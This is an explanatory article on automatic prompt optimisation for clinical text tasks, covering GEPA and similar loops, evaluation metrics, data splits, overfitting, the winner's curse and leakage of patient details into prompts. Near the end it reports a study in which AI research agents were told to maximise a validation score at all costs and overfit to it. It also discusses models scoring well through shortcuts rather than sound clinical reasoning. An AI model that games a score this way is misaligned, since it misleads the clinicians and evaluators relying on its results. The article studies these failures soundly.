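# Automatic prompt and rule optimisation on labelled clinical data: overfitting, shortcuts and departures from clinical reasoning

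## What is optimised, and against which labels

Automatic prompt optimisation uses a program, instead of a person, to improve the written instructions given to a language model. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) defines it as a search for effective prompts that keeps the model's weights (the numbers set by training) fixed. In medicine, the task is often to answer a yes-or-no question about a patient record, such as whether a note describes memory problems, whether the patient has stopped taking a medication, or whether the patient will be back in hospital within a month. The program has a model answer the question for dozens or hundreds of records whose answers are already known, counts the mistakes, obtains a reworded question and tries again. This procedure is called an optimisation loop, and the known answers are its labels. A loop can also work on a set of decision rules.

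Optimisation usually raises scores on the labelled records. Those scores are a poor guide to how the chosen wording will perform on other patients, because it was selected using the same records. A high score is also weak evidence of what the model based its answers on.

### Prompts and written rules

A prompt is all the text that a language model receives before it answers. Wolfe's *Automatic Prompt Optimization* lists the usual parts: an instruction, worked examples, background, the material to process, and headings or tags that separate them. *clickBrick prompt engineering*, a psychiatry study, starts with the single question "Does the patient show symptoms of depression?" and then adds a professional role, a short definition of depression, labelled example sentences and a request to think step by step. One prompt in *REACT-LLM* (2025), a benchmark of clinical prediction, reads "Will the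 patient be readmitted to hospital within 30 days after discharge?" and asks for a probability between 0 and 1, which a cut-off then converts to yes or no.

The wording of a prompt affects the answers a model gives. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, wrote three prompts that requested exactly the same information from hospital discharge summaries. Switching between them changed the extracted main reason for admission on roughly one note in eight. Switching to a larger model had a greater effect, changing it on close to half.

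A written decision rule states the grounds for its answer explicitly. For example, the HOSPITAL score, which doctors use to estimate the risk of readmission, gives one point each for low haemoglobin at discharge, low sodium at discharge, a procedure during the stay and an urgent admission; two points each for discharge from a cancer service and a stay of five days or more; and two or five points for earlier admissions in the past year, depending on how many there were. Comparing the total with a cut-off gives a yes or a no. A language model can apply such a rule by finding each item in the note. In practice, prompts and rules overlap. Saha and Edgcomb (2026), in *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, began with a one-sentence request to determine whether a note contained suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or self-injury. They ended with a prompt that was effectively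 a decision rule, allowing a "no" only if the patient denied suicidal thoughts and the note described no self-injury.

### Why hospitals want the loops

Readmission alone explains some of the interest. Ghosh, Khezrimotlagh and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions*, put the number in the United States at 3.8 million in 2018, at an average cost of $15,200 each. A hospital that wants to pick out the patients at risk could train a model of its own, but for many tasks with clinical text this takes a large labelled dataset, long computation and a round of approvals. A prompt is a page of text. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, argue that clinicians can read it before anyone uses it, auditors can store it, and staff can revise it when practice changes, whereas behaviour trained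 into a model is difficult to undo. It can also run on a small model inside the hospital's own network. (If an outside model does the rewriting, though, the notes it learns from still have to leave that network.)

Their own loop raised GPT-5's accuracy from 0.669 to 0.785 at judging whether a clinical text contained an error inserted by annotators. The two doctors who had taken the same test scored 0.796 and 0.716. The old prompt had led models to raise too many false alarms, so a plausible reason for the improvement is that the new prompt stated that acceptable variations in practice are not errors.

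Automatic optimisation also saves labour. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, clinicians first adjusted by hand the prompts used to find signs of cognitive decline in notes. TechTarget reported that this approach scaled badly and gave inconsistent results. Hossein Estiri, one of the researchers, told Fierce Healthcare that the automated version was much cheaper "because you don't need a human". An inexpensive edit can still do harm, and Saha and Edgcomb advise hospitals to treat any change to a prompt in use as a significant system update.

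### One cycle of a loop

Suppose a hospital has five discharge notes, invented for this example, and knows which of the patients were readmitted within 30 days. The first prompt is "Will this patient be readmitted within 30 days? Answer yes or no."

| Note | What it records | Readmitted? | Answer to first prompt | Answer to rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Woman of 81, heart failure, fourth admission this year | yes | yes | yes |
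| B | Man of 34, appendix removed, no complications | no | no | no |
| C | Man of 67, chronic lung disease, third admission this year, breathing easily at discharge | yes | no | yes |
| D | Woman of 58, severe pneumonia, intensive care, first admission in ten years, recovered | no | yes | no |
| E | Woman of 72, second planned hip replacement this year | no | no | yes |

The executor model, which applies the prompt to each note, gets three of the five right and errs on C and D. The program then passes the prompt, the two notes and their labels to an optimiser model, which may be a different and stronger one, with instructions to work out what went wrong and write a better prompt. The optimiser model returns a new version, called a candidate: "Answer yes if the patient has had two or more admissions in the past year, counting this one. Do not answer yes only because the illness was severe."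 The executor model runs through the notes again with the candidate and gets four right. C and D are now correct, but E is now wrong. The loop keeps the candidate because its score is higher. In the next cycle, the optimiser model will probably add a clause about planned operations to correct E.

Real loops work the same way, but with more notes and several candidates per round. The loop in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) ran for three rounds. The one in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) stops after a fixed number of rounds or after several rounds without improvement. It keeps a candidate only if it scores higher than the current prompt. This check is needed because rewrites can make a prompt worse. *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured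 EHR* (2026) describes a system that writes artificial notes from coded hospital data. Its second prompt did worse than its first, as shown by the pass rates of four successive prompts on the same 155 patient encounters: 88.4%, 83.9%, 91.6% and 94.2%.

### Counting the errors

"Four out of five" treats every mistake alike, which clinicians rarely do. The usual measures come from a table that crosses the rule's answers with the labels. Robinson and Hudali (2017), in *The HOSPITAL score and LACE index as predictors of 30 day readmission*, applied the HOSPITAL score to 432 discharges from a hospital in Illinois. With a total of five points or more counted as a yes, their figures give this table:

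| | Readmitted | Not readmitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule answers yes | 31 | 235 | 266 |
| Rule answers no | 4 | 162 | 166 |
| Total | 35 | 397 | 432 |

Prevalence is the share of records in which the outcome is present: 35 of 432, or 8%. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of true cases that the rule catches: 31 of 35, or 89%. Specificity is the share of the others that it correctly leaves alone: 162 of 397, or 41%. Precision is the share of its yes answers that are right: 31 of 266, or 12%. (These percentages follow from the counts; the ones printed in the paper differ by a few points.) The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

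F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The rule's F1 here is 0.21. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and stays close to the lower of the two, so a rule cannot get a high F1 by flagging every patient at risk while raising hundreds of false alarms. Accuracy is easier to inflate. The rule is right on 193 of the 432 discharges (45%), while a rule that always answered "no" would be right on 92% and find no patients at risk.

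Precision and F1 depend heavily on prevalence. If half the patients had been readmitted, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a precision of 60% and an F1 of 0.71. Many teams use equal numbers of positive and negative records for optimisation, so that the loop has enough of each. An F1 from such a set is not comparable with one from ordinary hospital records.

A single score can also hide a trade-off between sensitivity and precision. In *Decoding Complications*, a study of free-text entries in stroke registries, a second prompt raised GPT-5.4's F1 from 88.9% to 92.4%. Sensitivity rose from 83.3% to 92.9%, but precision fell from 95.3% to 91.9%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed complication is compared with a false one. Saha and Edgcomb recommend loosening a prompt's criteria when most errors are missed cases and tightening them when most are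 false alarms.

### Development, selection and test sets

The invented loop used the same five notes to find errors and to score the result. A sound design divides the labelled records into three separate sets. The loop may read the errors on the development set, but it uses the selection set only to choose among candidates. The team uses the test set once, after the final candidate is fixed. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation* followed this design, dividing its 100, 200 or 300 optimisation examples equally between the development and selection sets and keeping a separate test set for the end.

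Papers name these sets inconsistently, so the only reliable guide to a set's role is what the team did with it. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation* and Myles and colleagues both call the selection set the "validation" set, as is normal in machine learning. In medicine, validating a tool generally means testing the finished version. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, reviewed 201 papers on diagnosis from medical images and found that 118 used the word for tuning, 74 for final testing and 9 for both. Their count predates prompt optimisation, but the newer literature is also inconsistent. The synthetic-note study describes its team as validating each new prompt on the cohort whose failures had led to the change, which makes that cohort a development set. "Held-out" is also unreliable, since *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization* uses it for records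 that the loop scores in every round.

### Where the labels come from

Clinical labels come in three main kinds. Chart-review labels come from clinicians or trained readers, who read each note and record whether the condition is present. Billing-code labels come from the diagnosis codes the hospital assigned to the stay. Outcome labels come from a later event, such as readmission or death, regardless of what was written in the note.

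Chart review is slow, which limits how many notes can be labelled. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026), two readers labelled 380 notes for 29 conditions. Codes and outcomes are already in the hospital's databases and take almost no effort to collect, but both have problems as labels. Murin's code-based labels count a matching code as a yes but treat a missing code as no answer. An outcome label also involves choices that its name doesn't show. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts a patient who died within 30 days of discharge as readmitted. Robinson and Hudali could see only readmissions to their own hospital, so they counted a patient readmitted elsewhere as not readmitted.

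### Two ways to fail

An optimisation loop can overfit, so that its score does not carry over to new patients. It can also produce prompts or rules that score just as well on new patients but rely on grounds a clinician would reject.

The five notes show how easily the first can happen. "Answer yes for anyone over 60" would also have scored four out of five, with the same single error on E, so the score would have given no basis for choosing the rule about earlier admissions instead. The age rule would have done badly in Robinson and Hudali's hospital, where readmitted patients were younger than the rest, 56 on average against 62, and had more than twice as many admissions in the previous year. The loop at Mass General Brigham is a real example. HealthDay's *AI model can screen for cognitive impairment from clinical notes* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.93 on the balanced records used for refinement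 and 0.74 on an independent set with realistic prevalence. Lower prevalence by itself reduces F1 but not sensitivity, which fell from 0.91 to 0.62, meaning that the system missed a much larger share of the true cases.

The second failure does not lower the test score. A prompt may lead the executor model to a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not a reason for the decision, such as how reassuring the wording of a discharge note is. If the cue predicts readmission equally well in the test set, the score will still be excellent. Zhu and colleagues, who used ordinary prompts without a loop, found a roughly similar gap between score and reasoning. Their best model at predicting readmission from discharge notes reached an AUROC of 87.6%, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen readmitted patient above a randomly chosen other patient about seven times in eight.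 Five clinicians rated the accuracy and safety of its reasoning 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the best model's reasoning about deaths in hospital. This only suggests a shortcut, because much of the low rating may be due to wrong predictions. In the 100 cases that the study sorted by type of error, across its prediction tasks, 60 were false alarms, and only one of the 39 correct predictions drew a complaint of faulty logic.

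## How a loop rewrites a prompt

Optimisation loops differ mainly in what the optimiser model reads and which candidate prompts they keep. In GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), the optimiser model reads the executor model's reasoning as well as its mistakes, and the loop keeps candidates that succeed on cases where others fail. Myles and colleagues used GEPA to improve GPT-5's detection of errors in clinical texts.

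### GEPA step by step

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a short prompt, a set of labelled records, a scoring function and a budget that limits how many times the executor model may process a record. In the outline below, L marks the steps that use labels, and P marks the step where details from patient records can pass into the prompt.

```
split the labelled records into a development set and a selection set
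pool = [starting prompt]
score the starting prompt on every selection record              L

while budget remains:
    parent = a prompt drawn from the pool (rule explained below)
    batch = 3 random records from the development set
    answers = executor model applies parent to batch
    scores, feedback = compare answers with labels               L
    candidate = optimiser model reads parent, batch, answers
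                and feedback, and writes a new prompt            L P
    score candidate on the same batch                            L
    if candidate beats parent on the batch:
        add candidate to pool
        score candidate on every selection record                L

return the prompt with the best average on the selection set     L
```

GEPA's scoring function returns text as well as the usual number, and the optimiser model can learn from that text. For a programming task, the text may be a compiler's error message. For a yes-or-no question about a patient, it contains at least the correct answer, and a team can add a clinician's written explanation. The score can also penalise some errors more than others. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026), written for teams that screen research papers, combines correct labels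 with different penalties for different errors and a check that the output is valid. A hospital could likewise penalise a missed case more than a false alarm.

The optimiser model then receives the current prompt, the three records, the executor model's reasoning and answers, and the feedback. Its instructions are to infer a detailed description of the task, include "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task", and add any general strategy that worked. The optimiser returns a complete new prompt.

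This candidate first has to beat its parent on the same three records. With yes-or-no answers, that means getting at least one more right, which can happen by luck. Candidates that pass are then tested on the selection set, which had up to 300 records in the original experiments. This uses most of the allowed runs. GEPA needed only 79 to 737 runs on the development set to reach its best prompts.

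The last step is to choose which prompt to rewrite next. A simple loop would always take the one with the highest average score. GEPA also keeps prompts with lower averages if they are the best on at least some records. Suppose the five invented discharge notes from the earlier example serve as the selection set. The first prompt was right on A, B and E, and the rewritten one on A, B, C and D. The rewritten prompt has the better average, but GEPA keeps both because only the first was right about the planned hip replacement in E. It then picks the next prompt to rewrite at random, with each prompt's chance proportional to the number of records on which it has the top score, including ties. The rewritten prompt therefore has a four in seven chance of being chosen, and the first has a three in seven chance. A later candidate that got all five right would displace both, because it would do at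 least as well on every record and better on some. The surviving prompts form a Pareto frontier, which gives GEPA part of its name.

The rule for choosing which prompt to rewrite seems to matter. On four tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points. The gain fell to 6.1 points when the loop always rewrote the best prompt, and to 5.1 when it worked from the best four.

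### Earlier methods, and the comparison with reinforcement learning

Much of this has precedents. OPRO, from 2023, treated prompt writing as a black-box search, in which the optimiser model was given earlier prompts with their scores and proposed another. ProTeGi, from the same year, had the optimiser model read a batch of errors and write a criticism of the prompt. ProTeGi called this criticism a textual "gradient" because it indicates how to change the prompt, much as a mathematical gradient indicates how to change a network's weights during training. TextGrad later applied the idea to systems with several steps. DSPy is a programming framework in which developers write such systems as ordinary programs and software chooses the worked examples for each prompt. MIPROv2, an optimiser within DSPy, searches over instructions and worked examples together. It drafts a stock of each in advance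 (18 instructions and 18 sets of examples at its heaviest setting), then tries combinations, using a statistical model of the scores so far to choose the next one. GEPA drafts each instruction after reading the latest mistakes and writes no worked examples of this kind.

Agrawal and colleagues compared these approaches on six tasks: answering questions using several documents, checking claims, following precise instructions, protecting private information in queries, and solving two sets of mathematics problems. They also tested GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and adjusts its weights to make the better answers more likely.

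| Method | What it changes | Average score, Qwen3 8B | Average score, GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | nothing | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | weights | 48.9 | not run |
| MIPROv2 | instructions and examples | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | instructions | not run | 59.1 |
| GEPA | instructions | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GEPA used about 3,900 runs per task on average, and GRPO used 24,000. GEPA's largest lead was 19 points, on questions that draw on several documents. GRPO did better on one task, competition mathematics problems, by 38 to 32. Most of the GRPO results came from a variant that trains only a small add-on to the model, although the gap was similar with full training on a version of the claim-checking task.

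The instruction-following task may be the most informative of the six for a hospital, because its test set contained kinds of instruction that were absent from the development and selection sets. The other tasks mostly tested on examples similar to those in their development and selection sets. With each model, GEPA improved least on the instruction-following task, by 1.7 points with Qwen3 8B and 4.9 points with GPT-4.1 Mini.

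### How labels and patient details reach the wording

The loop uses labels to score candidate prompts and decide which to keep, and it also gives them to the optimiser model as feedback. How much the model can learn from this feedback depends on what the labels contain. A label in which a clinician has marked an incorrect sentence and written the correct one identifies the error. But when the label records only that the patient came back within 30 days, the model has to infer the reason from whatever seems to distinguish the notes in the batch.

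Patient details also enter the prompt through those notes. The most direct route is MIPROv2's worked examples, which are development records and so put patients' text in the prompt. Instructions can carry details too. *DP-OPT* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined a loop that wrote prompts for classifying film reviews and found that one prompt contained three training examples, copied word for word except for capital letters. *Prompt Triage* (Singhvi, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) gives a milder, medical example, a learned prompt for reading chest X-rays that twice includes the remark "In this case, the image showed increased opacity". The remark concerns one patient's image and would accompany every later X-ray. It does not identify the patient, but a similar remark about a rare disease or an unusual accident might.

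Prompts written by newer optimiser models also accumulate details of particular cases. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) describes GEPA prompts written by GPT-5.2 as resembling a checklist of don'ts, each added after a particular mistake, although its set-up allowed only small edits, which encourages such lists. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) ran GEPA with GPT-5.5 on computer tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, organised as lessons from named tasks, and included information that seemed to be hardcoded from them. The pass rate rose from 62.5% to 70.8% on the tasks used for optimisation, but on a larger set that included new tasks it was 54.5%, compared with 56.8% for the original prompt. This is weak evidence that the new prompt did harm. The percentages are consistent with 22 tasks run twice, in which case the two prompts differed by a single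 run. The three researchers also work for a company whose own method came first in the comparison.

*P^2O* (2026) argues that a separate selection set should eliminate a prompt that merely encodes the answer to a development record, because the prompt gains nothing on other records. This is a good argument for prompts that contain only memorised answers. A selection set protects privacy less well, because a prompt that combines a useful rule with a patient's details can be selected for the rule. Nothing in the loop removes the details, even if they don't improve the score.

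As a technical remedy, Hong and colleagues propose dividing the records into separate groups and having a model inside the organisation suggest the next word of the prompt from each group. They choose among the suggestions by a vote with random noise added, so that no single record has much influence on the wording. They also add noise when choosing among finished prompts, since that choice can reveal something about the records too. Across four text-classification tasks, the protected prompts averaged 81.4% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for the starting instruction and 80.4% for the loop that had copied its examples. Protection therefore caused little or no loss of accuracy on these tasks, but the texts were short and the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the result may not hold for long discharge notes.

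### Finding errors in clinical texts

The best clinical result for GEPA comes from MEDEC, a benchmark for detecting and correcting medical errors. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, MEDEC has 3,848 texts and five kinds of error: diagnosis, management, treatment, drug therapy and causal organism. Each text is either correct or contains one wrong sentence. Microsoft's part has 3,360 cases adapted from medical exam questions, and the University of Washington's part has 488 real hospital notes with identifying details removed. Annotators inserted the errors in both parts.

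Myles and colleagues optimised the prompts only on exam cases, using 2,189 for development and 574 for selection. They then tested the prompts on 597 further exam cases and 328 of the hospital notes. The table gives accuracy, with the scores of the benchmark's two doctors for comparison.

| | Exam cases | Hospital notes | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, starting prompt | 0.720 | 0.576 | 0.669 |
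| GPT-5, GEPA prompt | 0.816 | 0.729 | 0.785 |
| Qwen3-32B, starting prompt | 0.602 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3-32B, GEPA prompt | 0.700 | 0.671 | 0.690 |
| Doctor 1 | 0.813 | 0.760 | 0.796 |
| Doctor 2 | 0.689 | 0.772 | 0.716 |

Both models gained more on the hospital notes than on the exam cases, although the loop had never used a hospital note. GPT-5 gained about 15 points on the 328 hospital notes, far more than chance would produce in a sample of that size. This is good evidence against simple overfitting.

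The drop in false alarms may also explain why the prompt transferred so well. With the starting prompt, Qwen3-32B reported an error in 76.2% of the exam cases that had none. With the optimised prompt, it raised far fewer false alarms but missed slightly more real errors. A higher threshold for reporting an error helps wherever a model raises too many false alarms, whether the text comes from an exam or a ward.

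GPT-5's low starting score also accounts for part of its gain on the hospital notes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.719 on them with the starting prompt, almost the same as GPT-5 after optimisation. A hospital could therefore have got most of the improvement on these notes by switching from GPT-5 to Claude. Claude scored only 0.625 on the exam cases, so its advantage did not extend to the whole benchmark.

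The smallest models hardly benefited. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 0.539 to 0.515 on the combined test, and Qwen3-0.6B stayed at about 0.51. Models with at least 4 billion parameters did better, with Qwen3-4B rising from 0.544 to 0.619 and Qwen3-14B from 0.606 to 0.683. This matters to hospitals that want to keep notes on their own computers, because the cheapest models to run may be unable to use a longer, more detailed prompt.

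The prompt that GEPA produced for GPT-5 fills about a page, and most of it concerns when to report an error. Besides the line on acceptable variations in practice, it has instructions to be conservative and to correct only statements that are clearly wrong by standard medical knowledge. A shorter part gives medical facts, such as that infection of the heart's tricuspid valve is usually due to *Staphylococcus aureus* and that a discharge with no organisms on a Gram stain suggests chlamydia. Under another rule, a measurement split across two lines, with "mm" on one and "Hg." on the next, is not an error.

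A clinician could accept nearly all of this as grounds for a decision. The medical facts are sound, though they cover only a few situations and seem to come from particular development cases. The line about split measurements corrects for how the texts were formatted. The prompt also keeps the starting version's assumption that a text contains at most one error. MEDEC was designed that way, but a real note can easily contain two.

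MEDEC also suits the method unusually well. Annotators inserted each error, so the label comes with its explanation, and the feedback to the optimiser model included both the wrong sentence and its correction. Few hospital datasets have labels this detailed. Predictions of a billing code or a readmission date could be scored in the same way, but those labels would not show the optimiser model what the executor model had missed.

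Optimisation has also helped with far fewer labelled cases. In *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, Reddy, Majeedi and colleagues (2025) used MIPROv2 with GPT-4.1 to answer patients' questions from their hospital notes, citing the sentences that support each answer. They had 20 development cases. On 100 test cases, their system scored 51.5 overall, compared with 30.7 for a brief instruction and 41.9 for the same style of prompt with two hand-picked examples. Some of the gain may come from running the sentence-finding step five times and taking a majority vote.

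Here the threshold moved in the opposite direction. The brief instruction selected too few sentences and found 21.9% of the essential ones. The optimised system found 63.8%, but precision fell from 71.6% to 55.4%. In both studies, much of the improvement seems to have come from correcting a model that gave too many or too few positive answers. This correction is useful, but it requires less medical insight than one might infer from the scores alone.

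The team entered the competition again the next year with the same model and, judging by the case numbers, the same 20 development cases. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports first place in finding evidence, with an F1 of 63.7 against 63.2 for the runner-up. The test had only 47 cases. The paper gives no score for an unoptimised prompt, so the result shows that the method is competitive but not how much optimisation contributed.

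### Medical images and low starting scores

*Prompt Triage* reports the largest relative gains. Singhvi and colleagues tested ten open vision-language models on five tasks: answering radiology questions, classifying endoscopy images, classifying chest X-rays, judging skin tone and diagnosing skin disease. For each of the 50 combinations of model and task, they ran four optimisers, including GEPA and MIPROv2, on 500 training examples and repeated this three times. The median relative gain was 53%, and the largest exceeded 3,000%.

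Low starting scores explain much of this. A 10-point rise is a gain of 100% from a starting score of 10, but only 17% from 60. In the published results, the median gain works out at about 118% for the 27 combinations that started below 20 on their task's scale, and about 25% for the 23 that started higher. All five combinations in which no optimiser beat the starting prompt are in the higher group. The 53% is also somewhat inflated because it uses whichever of the four optimisers did best on the test set.

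The skin-tone task produced the most extreme figures. Models chose among three options, so guessing would have been right about a third of the time, but five of the ten models started between 0% and 16%. Scores that far below chance suggest a problem with the answer format more than an inability to see skin colour. The options were "12", "34" and "56", each standing for two neighbouring types on a six-point scale, and learned prompts in the study include an explanation of this code. MedGemma, a model trained on medical data, rose from 1.9% to 65.7% on this task, a relative gain of more than 3,000%. On the radiology questions, endoscopy images and chest X-rays, its original prompt scored higher than the prompts from all four optimisers.

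In the chest X-ray results, three different models have the same F1 of 20.4 after optimisation by various methods, with no variation between runs. Singhvi and colleagues attribute the lack of variation to repeated runs arriving at similar prompts, but that would not explain why different models have the same score. The prompts may have led all three models to give the same answer for nearly every image.

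The skin-disease results are more convincing because all ten models improved. Typically, the share of cases with the correct diagnosis among the first three suggestions rose from about 13% to 28%. However, the test set had only 104 images, and a tool that misses the diagnosis in more than two-thirds of cases is far from ready for clinical use.

### Results on newer models

Most of these models are now old. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and the version of GPT-5 in the MEDEC study dates from August 2025. Newer models may need less help, because they already do well with a one-line instruction.

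Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tested GEPA on two such models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. It still raised accuracy on mathematics problems, from 0.852 to 0.908 for DeepSeek and from 0.828 to 0.904 for Qwen. DeepSeek's gain came mainly from giving complete answers in a form that the scoring program could read, whereas more of Qwen's answers were actually correct.

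GEPA improved neither model on questions that draw on several documents. For Qwen, the loop searched for a better prompt but returned the starting one unchanged. The original study had reported its largest gain over reinforcement learning on this task. However, the two tests used models of different ages and also set up the task differently. In the earlier test, the system had to search for the documents, and the learned prompts helped it write better search queries. In the later test, each question came with ten paragraphs, including the two needed to answer it.

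Giummarra and colleagues use "headroom" for the gap between the starting score and the best score any prompt could achieve. Nobody can measure it in advance, but a strong starting score and failed attempts to improve the prompt by hand both suggest there is little of it. The clinical studies fit this account. GPT-5 had room to improve on MEDEC because it raised too many false alarms, and the skin-tone models had room because they apparently misread the options. A hospital with a recent model and a carefully written prompt should expect smaller gains than in either study.

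## Why the winning score is too high, and what held-out testing corrects

An optimisation loop normally reports the score of the winning candidate, and any winning score is partly luck. The same prompt will therefore usually do worse on new patients, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. This happens even if the optimiser model never saw the notes used to calculate that score.

### How much luck adds

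Suppose a loop has produced seven equally good candidates, each of which would be right on 80% of a very large collection of notes. The loop scores them on a selection set of 200. A prompt's score varies from one set of 200 notes to another, with a standard error of

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) = 0.028

A score of 0.77 or 0.83 would therefore be unremarkable. Any single candidate's score is right on average, but the highest of the seven tends to be too high. If the candidates make their errors independently, the highest score lies on average 1.35 standard errors above the true value, so the winner should score about 0.84. With 100 candidates, the gap grows to 2.51 standard errors and the winner should score about 0.87. The true accuracy is still 0.80 in both cases, so the apparent gain of 4 or 7 points would disappear on new notes.

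Assuming that the candidates' scores are independent usually overstates the effect. The candidates in a loop are rewrites of one another and are scored on the same notes, so all seven may fail on an ambiguous note and succeed on an easy one. If the 200 notes happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, which gives no candidate an advantage. Only notes that some candidates get right and others get wrong can decide the winner. With two independent candidates at 80% accuracy, exactly one would be right on 32% of notes. If that happens on only 10% of notes, the relevant standard error is √(0.10 / (2 × 200)) = 0.016. The winner of seven should then score about 0.82, and the winner of 100 about 0.84.

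Giummarra and colleagues estimated how much picking the best candidate inflated the winning score in one of their own GEPA runs, which had scored nine candidates on 100 records. They took the record-by-record differences between the winner and the starting prompt, subtracted the average gain, and simulated nine candidates that were no better than the starting prompt. Over 20,000 repetitions, the best of the nine showed a median gain of 2.6 points, and its gain exceeded 4.6 points in 5% of repetitions. A gain of two or three points on 100 records is therefore very weak evidence of improvement.

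Real candidates differ in quality, so some of a winner's lead is usually genuine. To measure how much, Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and scored every candidate on 600 further items. When they used 16 items to select the winner, its real advantage over the other candidates in its round was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task.

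Most candidates in these runs also performed worse than the prompts they were meant to replace. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were improvements. Keeping a candidate only if it scores higher gives limited protection, because a candidate that is truly worse by one standard error of the difference will still score higher about one time in six. A loop that runs for many rounds will accept some of these worse candidates and log each one as a gain.

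### A guarantee, and the records it does not cover

A standard result limits how far the scores can mislead. For K candidates and n records, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every candidate's score lies within

√( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

of its true accuracy. The derivation takes two steps. Hoeffding's inequality says that one score misses by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). The chance that any of K scores misses by that much is at most K times as large, and setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

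With 200 notes and δ = 0.05, the margin is 12 points for seven candidates and 14 for 100. Both margins are much wider than the expected excess because the guarantee has to hold for every candidate at once, whatever the true accuracies are. Adding candidates widens the margin only slightly because K is inside a logarithm. Halving the margin takes four times as many notes, and bringing all seven scores within 5 points of their true accuracies would take about 1,130.

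The formula requires the candidates' wording to be independent of the records, though the candidates need not be independent of each other. Their wording is not independent of the development set, because the optimiser model wrote them to correct the errors there. Setting K = 7 counts only the prompts that the loop wrote. The correct K includes every prompt it could have written in response to other notes, and for a page of free text that number is so large that the formula guarantees nothing.

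A selection set can also lose its protection through repeated use. Suppose a loop scores 20 candidates in turn on the same 200 notes, and the optimiser model receives only a yes or no on whether each was an improvement. There are about a million possible sequences of answers, each of which could have led to a different candidate, and this widens the margin to 21 points. If the model receives each exact score, the margin passes 50 points and is useless. *VERSE* (2026), which concerns loops that improve the software around a model, uses this kind of accounting to compare forms of feedback. A yes-or-no answer reveals least, a list of the tasks whose results changed reveals far more, and full transcripts reveal more still. GEPA's later candidates also depend on the selection set, because its record-by-record results determine which prompt GEPA rewrites.

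The field of adaptive data analysis studies this problem. An analysis is adaptive when each new question depends on answers already obtained from the same data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warned that repeated use of a holdout set can easily lead to overfitting to it, and they proposed a reusable version. The analyst gets scores from a program and never sees the holdout directly. If a candidate scores about the same on the training data and the holdout, the program returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If the two scores differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and it gives only a limited number of these noisy scores. Adding noise is a technique from differential privacy, the mathematics behind Hong and colleagues' protected prompts.

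The method suits large databases better than a few hundred labelled notes, because with so few notes the noise needed to protect the holdout would probably hide the small differences between prompts. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes an alternative for self-improving systems. The loop receives only a pass or fail result for each change, and the test for passing accounts for every possible sequence of decisions.

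These calculations assume the worst case, and ordinary reuse often causes less overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that machine-learning researchers have reused public benchmarks for years, and that most of their improvements carried over to new test sets. The study also caused overfitting deliberately, by giving AI research agents access to the validation data and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, that score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Overfitting seems to depend on how much of the data the optimiser can see and how aggressively it maximises the score, so a hospital should show the optimiser model as little of the selection set as possible.

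### Prompts that absorb particular cases

The winner's curse can occur even if nothing is wrong with the winning prompt. A separate problem arises when the prompt includes details specific to particular development records, as in the computer tasks described earlier. Such details should not raise the prompt's score on a selection set of unrelated records, but only a test set will reveal whether the winning prompt scored well by chance.

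In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to improve an agent that answers questions with cited sources. They divided the questions so that no topic appeared in more than one set, with 24 questions each in the development and selection sets and 500 in the test set. The best of seven prompts, including the original, raised the score on the selection set from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 20 points. On the test set, the score rose by only 8 points, from 0.702 to 0.781.

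Lumer and colleagues concluded that the gap came from choosing among a few prompts on 24 development questions with a noisy scoring system. Nearly half the words in the winning prompt were a memorised answer key to development questions, so someone who had only read the prompt would probably have blamed the key. Lumer and colleagues tested that explanation by running the prompt on the 24 development questions and on 96 new questions about the same topics. The answer key did not improve the score, even on the questions whose answers it contained.

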